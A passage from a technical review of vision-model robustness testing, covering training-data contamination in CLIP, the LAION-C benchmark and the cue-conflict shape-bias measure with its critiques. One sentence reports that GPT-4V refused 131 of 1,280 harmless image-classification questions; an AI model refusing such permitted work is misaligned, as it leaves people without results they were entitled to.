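| Without those too similar to ImageNet-Sketch | 192.6 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Without those too similar to ImageNet-R | 195.2 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Without those too similar to any of six test sets | 188.6 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

Deleting 8.3 million pictures from the training data lowered sketch accuracy by 5.4 points. The published line gives an expected sketch accuracy of about 14% at this level of ImageNet accuracy. Effective robustness therefore fell from about 36 points to 31, so roughly 85% of the gain remained. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that near-copies explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

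But the rule deletes a drawing of a dog only if it closely resembles a test drawing. Other sketches stay, including those of other animals. A model could learn from them what pencil lines look like and combine this with what it learned about dogs from photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged this and said that measuring the effect would require a classifier that could recognise every sketch in the data.

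### Training on photographs alone

A year later the group (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) built such a classifier in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They sorted 19,000 random pictures from the de-duplicated LAION by hand into natural pictures, renditions and ambiguous cases. They counted a picture as natural if it kept fine texture and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of these labels and set a threshold strict enough that, on a validation set, 98% of the pictures accepted as natural or as renditions were classified correctly.

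At least 7.9% of the de-duplicated LAION pictures were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training images. The training set from the earlier experiment excluded pictures too similar to any of the six test sets, but at least 6.4% of its pictures were still renditions. That is about 12 million pictures, or roughly three-quarters of the clear renditions in the collection before pruning.

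Mayilvahanan and colleagues used the classifier to extract 57 million photographs and trained a CLIP ViT-B/32 on those alone. For comparison, they trained the same model on 57 million random LAION pictures, and on a set in which renditions replaced 13 million of the photographs. They also used the classifier to remove pictures of the wrong kind from the test sets. The last two columns of the table show results on these cleaned test sets, averaged over five sets of photographs and seven of renditions.

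| Training set, 57 million pictures | Photographs | Renditions | Photographs, cleaned | Renditions, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.9% | 22.0% | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web pictures | 37.6% | 40.7% | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Removing the renditions from training hardly changed accuracy on photographs but lowered accuracy on cleaned renditions by about 22 points, so the photograph-only model was 45% as accurate on them as the comparison model. The cleaning matters because the test sets contain some ordinary photographs (4.9% of a hand-labelled sample from ImageNet-Sketch, 2.2% from ImageNet-R), which inflate the score of a model trained only on photographs.

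These averages include paintings, clip art, infographics and doodles, so the 45% does not apply directly to ImageNet-Sketch. In Mayilvahanan and colleagues' separate plots for ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, the photograph-only model is much closer to the line for ImageNet-trained networks than a model trained on renditions is. They conclude that the photograph-only model's generalisation drops to about the level of those networks.

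Together, the two experiments show that CLIP needs many drawings in its training data to score well on sketches, but not the test drawings or close copies of them. Photographs still help a little. In further runs, models trained on more photographs needed fewer added renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions.

The experiment has some weaknesses. The classifier's precision for photographs was 98% on the validation set but 95% on a separate test set, so one to three million of the 57 million pictures may not be clear photographs. Any drawings among them would help the photograph-only model, so the true loss may be larger. The group also didn't control which objects appeared in each set, but the models were nearly equally accurate on photographs, so this is unlikely to have caused a 22-point gap. Finally, 57 million pictures is about a seventh of CLIP's original training set. The loss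 was similar at every size from 4 to 57 million, which suggests it would persist with more pictures, but the group didn't train a photograph-only model on hundreds of millions.

Even if the training data contained sketches, a high sketch score is just as useful to someone who wants to sort scanned drawings, because the model does recognise drawings. But the score is then weak evidence that a model trained on one style can handle another. It also doesn't establish that the model relies on shape, which cue-conflict images test more directly.

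### The same problem in corruption tests, and LAION-C

Web pictures also include noisy, blurred, foggy and heavily compressed ones. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar pictures. A web-trained model with a low mCE may therefore have been trained on the test's corruptions, which ImageNet-C's rule was meant to prevent.

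Their response was a new test with six distortions too artificial to be common online:

- mosaic: small ImageNet pictures of matching colour replace the tiles of the image
- glitch: blocks of the image move sideways and its colour channels drift apart
- vertical lines: short, bent line segments replace the image's content
- geometric shapes: 150 to 1,000 overlapping figures cover the image
- stickers: 100 to 1,200 small patches from other pictures cover it
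- luminance checkerboard: alternate cells of a grid become brighter or darker

Each distortion has five levels, as in ImageNet-C. To make it practical to compare classifiers with people, Li and colleagues grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as "dog" and "boat", and used 273 validation photographs for each broad class. This gives about 131,000 distorted images. Random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time.

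To check that the new test is unfamiliar, they compared image features using the Fréchet inception distance, which is larger when the features of two collections differ more in average and spread. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. They also cite the lower accuracies on LAION-C, but this is weaker evidence, since a test can be hard simply because its images hide the object.

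Some information survives the distortions. A web-trained ViT improved from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines after further training on 336,000 distorted images. Li and colleagues did this training only to show that the test is solvable, and they ask others not to train on it.

The study tested 58 vision models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, as well as 19 people in a laboratory. Each person saw an image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a class.

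| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Glitch | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| **All six** | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% |

EVA-G, a large ViT, was the best model overall. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 19.9%, and GPT-4o scored 54.1%. According to Li and colleagues, people used to outperform models, but the best models now match or beat the best people.

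The "best person" in the last row must combine results from several people, because each person saw 600 images, apparently with only two of the six distortions. About six people therefore saw each distortion. The models' lead comes mostly from the checkerboard and the two distortions that cover the object. At the highest level, stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think some models identify it from the visible background. People and models tend to err on different images. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement about which images are hard and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with people was at most about 0.45.

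Still, the networks trained on the most data did far better than ImageNet-trained ones on distortions they had probably never seen, which suggests that web-trained models' robustness to corruptions doesn't come entirely from having seen similar ones in training. Model rankings also changed between tests. Across 40 models, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between ImageNet-C and LAION-C was 0.66, which means that the two tests order about 83% of pairs the same way. LAION-C will probably lose its advantage if its images, or similar ones, spread online and enter later training sets.

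### Judging a reported score

Suppose a new encoder reports 90% on ImageNet-R. These steps help decide what the figure supports:

1. List every dataset the model learned from, including any used for fine-tuning, for the final classifier or for adjustments during the test. An encoder trained only on photographs can still have a classifier trained on drawings.
2. If the data are available, estimate the share of renditions. The annotator for the LAION experiment labelled 750 to 1,000 pictures an hour, so a random sample of 1,000 takes little more than an hour. If 8% of the sample are renditions, the standard error is about 0.9 points.
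3. Search the training data for near-copies of the test pictures, and report accuracy with and without them. This deals with copied pictures only, since a model can learn a style from millions of other drawings.
4. Compare the model with one that has the same architecture, training method and number of training pictures, but no renditions. If nobody can afford to train that model, use a line fitted to many networks, and report effective robustness together with the accuracy itself. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 is a poor comparison on its own, because it differs from the encoder in nearly everything.
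5. Check that both scores use the same procedure. Zero-shot classification, a trained linear classifier and test-time adaptation give different numbers for the same encoder.

If the developer hasn't disclosed the training data, a tester can claim that the model recognises 90% of the pictures in ImageNet-R, but not that it generalises to unseen styles, because a model trained on web data has probably seen many drawings, paintings and toys. Testing on newly made, unpublished drawings would rule out the possibility that the model saw copies of them in training, but it could still be familiar with drawings in general. A good LAION-C score wouldn't support the claim about unseen styles either, because LAION-C tests distorted photographs.

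## Measuring shape bias with cue-conflict images

A classifier trained on photographs may fail on a drawing because it depends on texture, which the drawing lacks, or because it was not trained on drawings. Geirhos and colleagues encountered this ambiguity in 2018 and designed cue-conflict images to avoid it. Later papers that call a model "shape-biased" or "texture-biased" mostly use the same images and the same formula.

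### Tests without a conflict

Geirhos and colleagues wanted to find out whether CNNs recognise objects by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes over successive layers, or mostly by local surface patterns. BagNets, the networks limited to small squares of the image, had already reached fairly high accuracy on ImageNet with only local information, but ordinary CNNs may not work the same way.

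"ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture" defines texture as an image region whose statistics are the same everywhere, such as fur or elephant skin. Under this definition, a picture full of bottles is also a texture, though a single bottle is not. The paper defines shape as all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside its outline.

In the first five experiments, people and four CNNs (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) sorted pictures into 16 categories. The pictures differed in the cues they contained:

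| Version | Images | Main cues left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour photograph on white | 160 | Shape, texture, colour | People and CNNs recognised almost all |
| Greyscale | 160 | Shape, texture | The same |
| Texture only | 48 | Texture, colour | The same |
| Black silhouette | 160 | Outline | CNNs did much worse than people |
| Edges from an edge detector | 160 | Contours | CNNs fell further behind |

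The results in the last two rows fit the texture account, but these tests can't separate the two explanations either, because black shapes and edge images are as unfamiliar to an ImageNet-trained network as sketches are.

Removing shape or texture cues from an image tends to make it look less like a photograph. A cue-conflict image keeps both cues but has them indicate different classes, so the classifier's answer shows which cue it followed.

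### Building the images

The procedure had four steps:

1. Collect 160 object photographs with white backgrounds (10 for each of the 16 categories) and 48 texture photographs (3 per category). Replace any picture that one of the four CNNs gets wrong.
2. Pair every shape category with every texture category, which gives 16 × 16 = 256 pairs.
3. For each pair, draw five combinations of an object photograph and a texture photograph at random. This gives 1,280 images, or 80 per shape category, out of 7,680 possible combinations.
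4. Merge the two photographs in each combination by iterative style transfer.

The check in step 1 makes the answers interpretable. If a network couldn't recognise a patch of elephant skin by itself, its failure to answer "elephant" for a cat with elephant skin wouldn't be evidence that it prefers shape to texture. The 16 categories are five animals (cat, dog, bear, bird and elephant), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six everyday objects (chair, oven, clock, bottle, knife and keyboard).

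Iterative style transfer, which Gatys, Ecker and Bethge published in 2016, adjusts the pixels of an image over many steps until a CNN's internal responses to it meet two conditions. At each position, the responses should resemble those to the object photograph, which preserves the layout. Across the whole image, the correlations between feature maps should resemble those for the texture photograph. If $F_{ik}$ is the response of feature map $i$ at position $k$, the correlation between maps $i$ and $j$ is

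$$G_{ij}=\sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

If one map has the values 1 and 3 at two positions and another has 2 and 0, then $G = 1\times2+3\times0 = 2$. Swapping the two positions in both maps still gives 2, so $G$ depends on which patterns occur together but not on where they occur. This is why the elephant skin spreads over the white background as well as the cat. The AdaIN method used to make Stylized-ImageNet matches only the mean and standard deviation of each map.

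In the best-known example, ResNet-50 gave the plain cat photograph a 71.1% probability of being a tabby cat and the elephant skin an 81.4% probability of being an Indian elephant. For the merged image, its top answer was "Indian elephant", at 63.9%, and none of its top three answers was a kind of cat.

### Testing people on the same images

Ten people aged 20 to 29 each saw all 1,280 images in a dark cabin. Each trial showed a fixation square for 300 milliseconds, then the image briefly, then pink noise for 200 milliseconds. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons, one per category. The noise limits processing of the image after it disappears, which makes the comparison fairer because the CNNs process an image in a single pass.

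The paper gives the image duration as 300 milliseconds in the main text and 200 in the appendix. The appendix is probably right. It lists 2.2 seconds per trial and 47 minutes for the whole experiment, and 1,280 trials of 2.2 seconds take 46.9 minutes. With 300-millisecond images, the experiment would have taken 49 minutes.

The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. The researchers asked participants to click on the category they saw, guessing if unsure, and told them, "There is no right or wrong answer, we are interested in your subjective impression". Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy in the experiments that had right answers, but not in this one.

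Two more groups of ten people saw the same images. Those told to ignore texture answered almost exactly as the neutral group had. Those told to ignore shape still mostly chose the shape category, about 70% of the time according to *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2025). People therefore find it hard to suppress their preference for shape, at least when they see an image for a fraction of a second.

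Geirhos and colleagues also made conflict images in a simpler way, by cutting a silhouette out of a texture photograph. People again preferred shape, and the CNNs still preferred texture, but less strongly than with the style-transfer images. The researchers consider this version harder to interpret because its shape and texture are not clearly separate.

### The formula

Each answer to a cue-conflict image matches the shape category, the texture category or neither. If $N_{\text{shape}}$ and $N_{\text{texture}}$ are the numbers of answers of the first two kinds,

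$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}$$

The formula excludes answers that match neither cue, such as "clock" for a cat with elephant skin. Texture bias is 100% minus shape bias.

Take an invented classifier and the 1,200 images whose two categories differ:

| Answer | Number | Share of all images |
|---|---|---|
| Shape category | 180 | 15% |
| Texture category | 540 | 45% |
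| Neither | 480 | 40% |

The shape bias is 180 / (180 + 540) = 25%. Gavrikov and colleagues write the same formula in terms of accuracy. They divide the shape accuracy (15%) by the cue accuracy, which is the sum of the shape and texture accuracies (15% + 45% = 60%). This also gives 25%.

Dividing the shape answers by all 1,200 images would give 15% instead, but that figure would mix a preference for texture with a failure to recognise either cue. Cue accuracy still needs to be reported, because a program that guessed at random among the 16 categories would match each cue on about 75 images, giving a shape bias of 50% but a cue accuracy of only 12.5%. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) objects that the shape-bias ratio makes models that use the cues very differently look alike, and questions whether the images contain clean cues.

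### Choices that change the score

The first choice is how to turn probabilities for 1,000 ImageNet classes into one of 16 answers. The 16 categories cover 227 ImageNet classes, and the standard procedure ignores the other 773, as class masking does for ImageNet-R. But the categories differ greatly in size. "Elephant" contains two classes, Indian and African, while "dog" contains many breeds. Suppose a network gives 20% to Indian elephant, 10% to African elephant and 0.5% to each of 100 dog breeds:

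- Adding up the probabilities gives 30% for "elephant" and 50% for "dog", so the answer is "dog".
- Averaging them gives 15% for "elephant" and 0.5% for "dog", so the answer is "elephant".

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, use the average and give a reason from probability theory. Training on ImageNet shows a network roughly equal numbers of pictures from every class, so its probability for class $k$ given image $x$ is proportional to how likely the image is under that class:

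$$p(k\mid x)\propto p(x\mid k)$$

If all $n_C$ classes in a category $C$ are equally common within it, then

$$p(x\mid C)=\frac{1}{n_C}\sum_{k\in C}p(x\mid k)\propto\frac{1}{n_C}\sum_{k\in C}p(k\mid x)$$

All 16 categories occur equally often as shapes in the experiment, so the best answer is the category with the highest average probability. Summing the probabilities instead would mean assuming that dogs are about fifty times as common as elephants.

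Averaging can also produce odd results. If a network gives 60% to "whippet" and 2% to each elephant class, the average over 100 breeds is 0.6% for "dog" and 2% for "elephant", so the recorded answer is "elephant". The derivation allows this because it treats a whippet as a rare kind of dog, but few people would interpret that output as "elephant". Retraining the last layer on 16 categories would avoid the problem, but the 2021 paper rejects this because training choices could affect the bias.

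A second choice is how to treat the 80 images whose shape and texture come from the same category, such as a bicycle covered in bicycles. Geirhos and colleagues exclude them because their cues don't conflict. Suppose the invented classifier got 72 of these right. Counting them as shape answers would raise its shape bias from 25% to 252 / 792 = 32%. Counting each one as both a shape and a texture answer would give 252 / 864 = 29%.

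The score also depends on whether one pools all images or averages over categories. Suppose a classifier chooses either the shape or the texture category on 60 cat-shaped images and 10 knife-shaped images, and chooses shape on 30 of the former and 1 of the latter. Its shape bias is 50% for cats and 10% for knives, which averages to 30%. Pooling gives 31 / 70 = 44%, because 60 of the 70 answers are for cat-shaped images. Averaging over categories keeps easy categories from dominating but gives a lot of weight to ratios based on few answers. A paper should state which method it used, particularly if it compares its score with another paper's.

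Researchers can also measure shape bias without class labels. Psychologists test young children by giving an unfamiliar object a made-up name and asking which of several other objects has the same name. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, adapted this test to networks. They took a cue-conflict image as the anchor, a second image with the same shape, and a third with the same texture. They then compared the vectors that the network computes just before its final classification layer. They counted a shape answer if the anchor's vector was closer to the shape match's vector, and a texture answer otherwise.

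This procedure discards nothing, and random guessing would again give 50%. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 2% on 33,600 such triplets made from the original cue-conflict images, compared with about 20% by the usual method. Scores from the two methods are not comparable, even for the same images and network.

The shape bias of models such as CLIP, which classify an image by comparing it with captions, may also depend on how the captions are worded. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) reports a shape bias of 80% for CLIP with one caption per class, "A bad photo of a" followed by the class name, and 57% with 80 captions per class combined. Gavrikov and colleagues measured about 60% for the same CLIP architecture, ViT-L/14, and got consistent results from several caption templates and combinations, so the 80% is hard to explain.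 A CLIP score is of little use without the captions that produced it.

### The first results

People chose the shape category in 95.9% of the answers that matched either cue. The CNNs mostly chose texture:

| | Shape bias | Texture bias |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

AlexNet, the oldest and least accurate of the four networks, had the most human-like preference, so higher accuracy on photographs did not bring a closer match to people. Geirhos and colleagues found similar texture biases in ResNet-152 (very deep), DenseNet-121 (very wide) and SqueezeNet (very small). A ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, another large collection of photographs, had much the same bias as one trained on ImageNet, so ImageNet was not the only cause.

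For both people and CNNs, a substantial share of answers matched neither cue. Geirhos and colleagues note that many of the merged images seem hard to recognise. The 95.9% for people counts only answers that matched one of the cues, so it leaves out the images they could not recognise.

### Scores since 2021

The 2021 paper tested 52 models on the same images. ViTs and adversarially trained CNNs had a higher shape bias than most standard CNNs, but no model matched the shape bias of people.

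Very large models came closer. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) introduced ViT-22B, more than five times as large as the largest comparable ViT before it, and claimed the best agreement with people on shape and texture at that time. Jaini and colleagues list a version of it, trained on 4 billion images, at 87%. In the same list, a ViT-L trained on a larger version of ImageNet, with about 14 million images, had 42%, and ResNet-50 had 21%. (The 2018 figure for ResNet-50 was 22.1%, so differences of a point between papers probably mean nothing.)

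The highest scores come from a different kind of classifier. Jaini and colleagues took models built to generate pictures from text and used them to classify pictures. For the image generators Imagen and Stable Diffusion, which produce pictures by removing noise step by step, they did the following:

1. Add random noise to the test image.
2. Have the model remove the noise once for each class, with a caption that names the class.
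3. Measure how far each reconstruction is from the test image.
4. Average over many noise samples and noise levels, and choose the class with the smallest difference.

A caption that fits the picture should help Imagen and Stable Diffusion to restore it. Parti can directly compute how probable an image is given a caption. The shape bias was 99% for Imagen, 93% for Stable Diffusion and 92% for Parti. Individual people in the 2018 experiment scored from 92% to 99%, so all three models were within the human range.

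Imagen's small input size may explain part of its score. The cue-conflict images are 224 pixels wide, and Jaini and colleagues shrank them to 64 pixels for Imagen, which blurs fine texture but leaves the outline intact. They found that models that did better on blurred images also tended to have a higher shape bias (correlation 0.59). But shrinking can't explain the other two results, because Parti received images 256 pixels wide and Stable Diffusion 512. The three generators also differ from ordinary classifiers in training data, size and text processing, and Jaini and colleagues don't claim to have separated the effects of these factors. The method is impractical because it has to run the model at least once for every possible class.

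A larger model does not necessarily have a higher shape bias. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) compares two CLIP models trained on LAION-80M. The larger one, ViT-L/14, had a shape bias of 54%, 9 points lower than the smaller ViT-B/32. The paper also reports considerable shape bias for CLIP models that use a CNN as the image encoder, so the ViT design cannot be the whole reason for CLIP's high scores.

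Gavrikov and colleagues extended the test to vision-language models, which combine an image encoder with a large language model and answer in words. They asked each model which of 16 lettered options best described the image. In a second version, they asked for a short caption, then used a text-embedding model to find the class name closest in meaning to it. Shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8% for the questions. For captions it was mostly between 54.1% and 73.2%, with one model at 38.2%. Among the models that could do both tasks, shape bias averaged 61.6% for questions and 63.9% for captions, while cue accuracy averaged 78.9% and 71.0%. Cue accuracy was lower for captions because some were too general to name any class.

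Most of these models use CLIP as their encoder, but their answers can differ from the encoder's. Among the pairs that Gavrikov and colleagues compared, the full model's shape bias ranged from 9.5 points below its encoder's to 7.4 points above. They could also read the probabilities that three models gave to the lettered options, and found that nearly all the probability went to a single option. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, a small open model, the shape and texture classes were the top two options for only 17.7% of images. A shape bias of 60% in such a model therefore means that it chose the shape class for 60% of the images where it chose either the shape or the texture class, not that it weighted the two cues 60 to 40 in each image.

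GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, refused to answer 131 of the 1,280 questions (about 10%), while the other models refused less than 1%. Refusals count as matching neither cue, so Gavrikov and colleagues treat the shape bias as unaffected. That holds only if GPT-4V was as likely to refuse images it would have classified by shape as images it would have classified by texture.

The newest scores are for networks trained to favour shape. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (2025), Lu, Thorat and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on pictures that began blurred and low in contrast and colour, then improved over training, as an infant's vision does. On ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs, shape bias was 34% with ordinary training and 70%, 83% and 90% with three versions of the new training. Compared with the ordinary network, the version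 with 70% shape bias was slightly more accurate on photographs (65.0% against 63.0%), while the one with 83% was 4.3 points less accurate. On a smaller collection, the strongest version reached a shape bias of 94%.

Lu and colleagues describe this as the strongest reliance on shape reported so far, but Imagen's 99%, reported in 2023, is higher. Their comparison includes supervised, self-supervised and vision-language models but no generative classifiers. They also average shape bias over categories, so small differences from papers that pool images may come from the averaging method.

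| Model | Year reported | Shape bias | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2018 | 22.1% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| ViT-L, 14 million images | 2023 | 42% | Jaini and colleagues |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 80 captions per class | 2023 | 57% | Jaini and colleagues |
| ViT-22B, 4 billion images | 2023 | 87% | Jaini and colleagues |
| Parti | 2023 | 92% | Jaini and colleagues |
| Stable Diffusion | 2023 | 93% | Jaini and colleagues |
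| Imagen | 2023 | 99% | Jaini and colleagues |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-80M | 2024 | 54% | *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-80M | 2024 | 63% | *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* |
| Vision-language models, lettered questions | 2025 | 52.9–73.8% | Gavrikov and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, ecoset, ordinary training | 2025 | 34% | Lu and colleagues |
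| ResNet-50, ecoset, developmental training | 2025 | 70–90% | Lu and colleagues |
| Adults | 2018 | 95.9% | Geirhos and colleagues |

A search found no published cue-conflict score for a frontier model released in 2026. The commercial models that Gavrikov and colleagues tested, such as GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, are several generations old, so current ones may no longer score between 50% and 75%.

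### How firm the human figure is

The human score has changed less than the models' scores partly because nobody in these papers measured it again. The 2021 paper and Gavrikov and colleagues both reused the 2018 answers for the cue-conflict images. The widely repeated 96% comes from the same ten young adults. Lu and colleagues report 97 adults, but that is the total for all nine experiments in the 2018 study, so it probably overstates how many people saw these images.

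Evidence from other groups partly supports the figure. Lu and colleagues cite an average shape bias of 88% for 21 children aged four to six, so the preference is already strong at an early age. Results from monkeys are less consistent. For the conference poster *Revisiting shape versus texture bias in primate vision*, Zaidi and Kar (2024) trained two macaques to tell ten kinds of object apart in two-way choices, then tested them on the cue-conflict images. Without a conflict, the animals' accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.89, depending on the shape. With a conflict, accuracy varied a lot between pairs of categories and fell to 0.14 for elephant shapes with chair texture, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Two animals provide only weak evidence, but the results suggest that a strong and uniform preference for shape may not be common to all primates.

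## Faults in the cue-conflict score and proposed repairs

ResNet-50 has a shape bias of about 22% on the cue-conflict test, compared with 96% for people. Several research groups have argued that part of this gap comes from how Geirhos and colleagues made the images, computed the score and collected the human answers. The data support some of these objections much better than others.

### Texture pictures that contain shapes

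Geirhos and colleagues used close-ups of skin or fur as texture pictures for animals. Many man-made objects have no such distinctive surface, so for these they used photographs of many copies of the object, such as rows of bottles. Each bottle still has its outline, and Burgert and colleagues point out that style transfer carries some of these contours into the merged image, together with the colours. If a network answers "chair" for one of their examples, a boat with the texture of chairs, it may have recognised part of a chair by its shape, but this still counts as a texture answer.

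*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* tests for this leakage by comparing classes. If style transfer separated the two cues cleanly, classes whose shapes are easy to recognise in cue-conflict images should also be easy to recognise as silhouettes or edge drawings, and texture accuracy should be unrelated to either. Across a range of ImageNet-trained CNNs and ViTs, shape accuracy on cue-conflict images rose with accuracy on edge drawings but not with accuracy on silhouettes, and texture accuracy was also related to accuracy on images showing only shape. This evidence is indirect, because there are only 16 classes and some may be easy in every form.

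### Texture in the background

Style transfer also spreads the texture over the white background. A CNN combines local evidence from every position, so a picture of a thin airplane with clock texture has evidence for "clock" at most positions and for "airplane" at only a few.

To measure the effect of background texture, Tartaglini and colleagues faded the background of the cue-conflict images to white, leaving texture only inside the object's outline. In their test with triplets of images, the shape bias of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 rose from 2% with the original background to slightly above 50% with a white one. A ViT, CLIP and a network trained on video from a child's head camera reached 70% to 80%, and a ResNet-50 trained without labels, with the DINO method, reached nearly 100%. The supervised networks followed a very similar pattern under the original classification procedure, so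 the triplet test alone doesn't explain the change.

Part of the effect could be an artefact, because an untrained ResNet-50 also had a fairly strong shape bias. This was possibly because an image and its shape match had their outlines in exactly the same place. Tartaglini and colleagues moved the objects to random positions, and every network's shape bias stayed above 50%. They also made 256 new images by cutting 16 simple shapes out of 16 textures, none of them from the networks' training categories. Scores were lower on these images, and some networks preferred texture when the shapes were large. With the shapes in random positions, the untrained ResNet-50 scored about 50%, as expected of an untrained network, and the trained ResNet-50 and ViT scored higher than their untrained versions.

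A white background also makes the outline easier to see, so the higher scores reflect clearer shape as well as weaker texture. The result also depends on the images, since the CNNs in the 2018 study still preferred texture in silhouettes cut out of texture photographs. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest this may be because such silhouettes lack the object's inner contours and can contain recognisable parts of another object.

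Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, repeated the background masking with 86 networks and found consistent and substantial increases in shape bias. This raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised images did. Background texture therefore probably explains a good part of the CNNs' low scores, but the amount varies between image sets.

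### Textures that people cannot recognise

A preference between two cues means little if one of them is illegible. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* reports a web survey in which 22 people named both the shape class and the texture class of cue-conflict images. They got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. They also often disagreed with each other about the textures. Fleiss' kappa measures such agreement:

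$$\kappa=\frac{\bar{P}-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Here $\bar{P}$ is how often two people give the same answer for the same image, and $P_e$ is how often they would do so by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. If people use all 16 categories equally often, $P_e$ is 1/16, and these kappas mean that two people named the same shape about 75% of the time and the same texture about 34% of the time.

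In 2018, people recognised nearly all of the texture photographs when shown them on their own, so merging them with objects probably destroys much of the information, although the less controlled survey may also have lowered the scores. This weakens the human figure of 96%, because people can't choose a texture they don't recognise. It may also explain why people told to ignore shape in the 2018 control experiment still mostly gave the shape class. They may have been unable to make out the texture, rather than unable to suppress a preference for shape.

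For CNNs the imbalance goes the other way. When ImageNet-trained CNNs could answer with any of their 1,000 labels, they named the shape class for 4% of the images and the texture class for 21%. The low shape accuracy could come from flaws in the images or from the networks ignoring shape. Distinguishing these explanations requires testing each cue alone.

### What the ratio leaves out

Shape bias measures cue preference, which is whether a network follows shape or texture when the two conflict. It doesn't measure cue sensitivity, which is how well the network recognises a class from one cue alone. A network that classifies 8% of images by shape and 2% by texture has a shape bias of 80%, as does one that classifies 80% by shape and 20% by texture. A network's shape bias can therefore rise simply because it got worse at recognising texture.

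Reporting cue accuracy next to the shape-bias ratio is an easy partial fix. A shape bias of 80% with a cue accuracy of 10% means that the network gives the shape class for 8% of the images and the texture class for 2%. But these percentages still don't measure how sensitive the network is to each cue, because a cue-conflict image allows only one answer. A network that gives the shape class for 80% of the images can give the texture class for at most 20%, even if it could name every texture when shown alone.

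### Sixteen categories and silhouette icons

Restricting the answers to 16 categories, like class masking on ImageNet-R, can turn a wrong answer into a right one. If a network's first guess for a cat-shaped image is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", the recorded answer may well be "cat", and the image counts as a success for shape.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* gives scores with and without this restriction. It matters little for an ordinary ResNet-50, whose shape bias is 22% with 16 categories and 18% or 19% with all labels (two tables in the paper disagree). For a ResNet-50 with strong adversarial training, the shape bias rises from 74% with 16 categories to 90% with all labels. The restriction is well justified when the aim is to compare networks with people, because the people also had only 16 options.

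Participants in the 2018 experiment answered by clicking icons, and Burgert and colleagues object that these icons were silhouettes. Someone who noticed both the cat's shape and the elephant skin might have clicked on the cat because its icon looked more like the picture. Tartaglini and colleagues raise the same possibility. The experiments with different instructions don't rule this out, because participants chose from the same icons. Burgert and colleagues used written class names and a "not clear" button in their own experiment, but they showed no cue-conflict images, so the effect of the icons on the participants' 96% score remains unknown. Repeating the 2018 experiment with written names would measure it.

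### REFINED-BIAS

Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *REFINED-BIAS*, describe a replacement for the cue-conflict test that measures each cue separately. They define texture as a pattern that repeats consistently within patches of various sizes, and shape as a geometric structure that doesn't repeat, including both the outline and distinctive parts inside it. They made the test images as follows:

1. Choose 20 classes based on ImageNet: ten that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clock and hourglass, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberry, cheetah and brain coral.
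2. Collect 300 pictures per class, ten from ImageNet and the rest from the web, for a total of 6,000.
3. For shape, separate the object from its background, blur its interior to remove texture, and draw the remaining contours as white lines on black.
4. For texture, cut patches of four sizes from inside the object and rearrange them so that no outline remains.
5. Inspect the results and remove faulty images.

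People recognised 99% of the shape images and 87% of the texture images, with kappas of 0.98 and 0.80. ImageNet-trained CNNs, choosing from all their labels, got 46% and 63% right. Both cues are therefore much easier to recognise in these images than in the cue-conflict images.

The score uses the rank of the correct class among all of the network's labels. If $r_i$ is that rank for image $i$, and there are $N$ images of one kind, then

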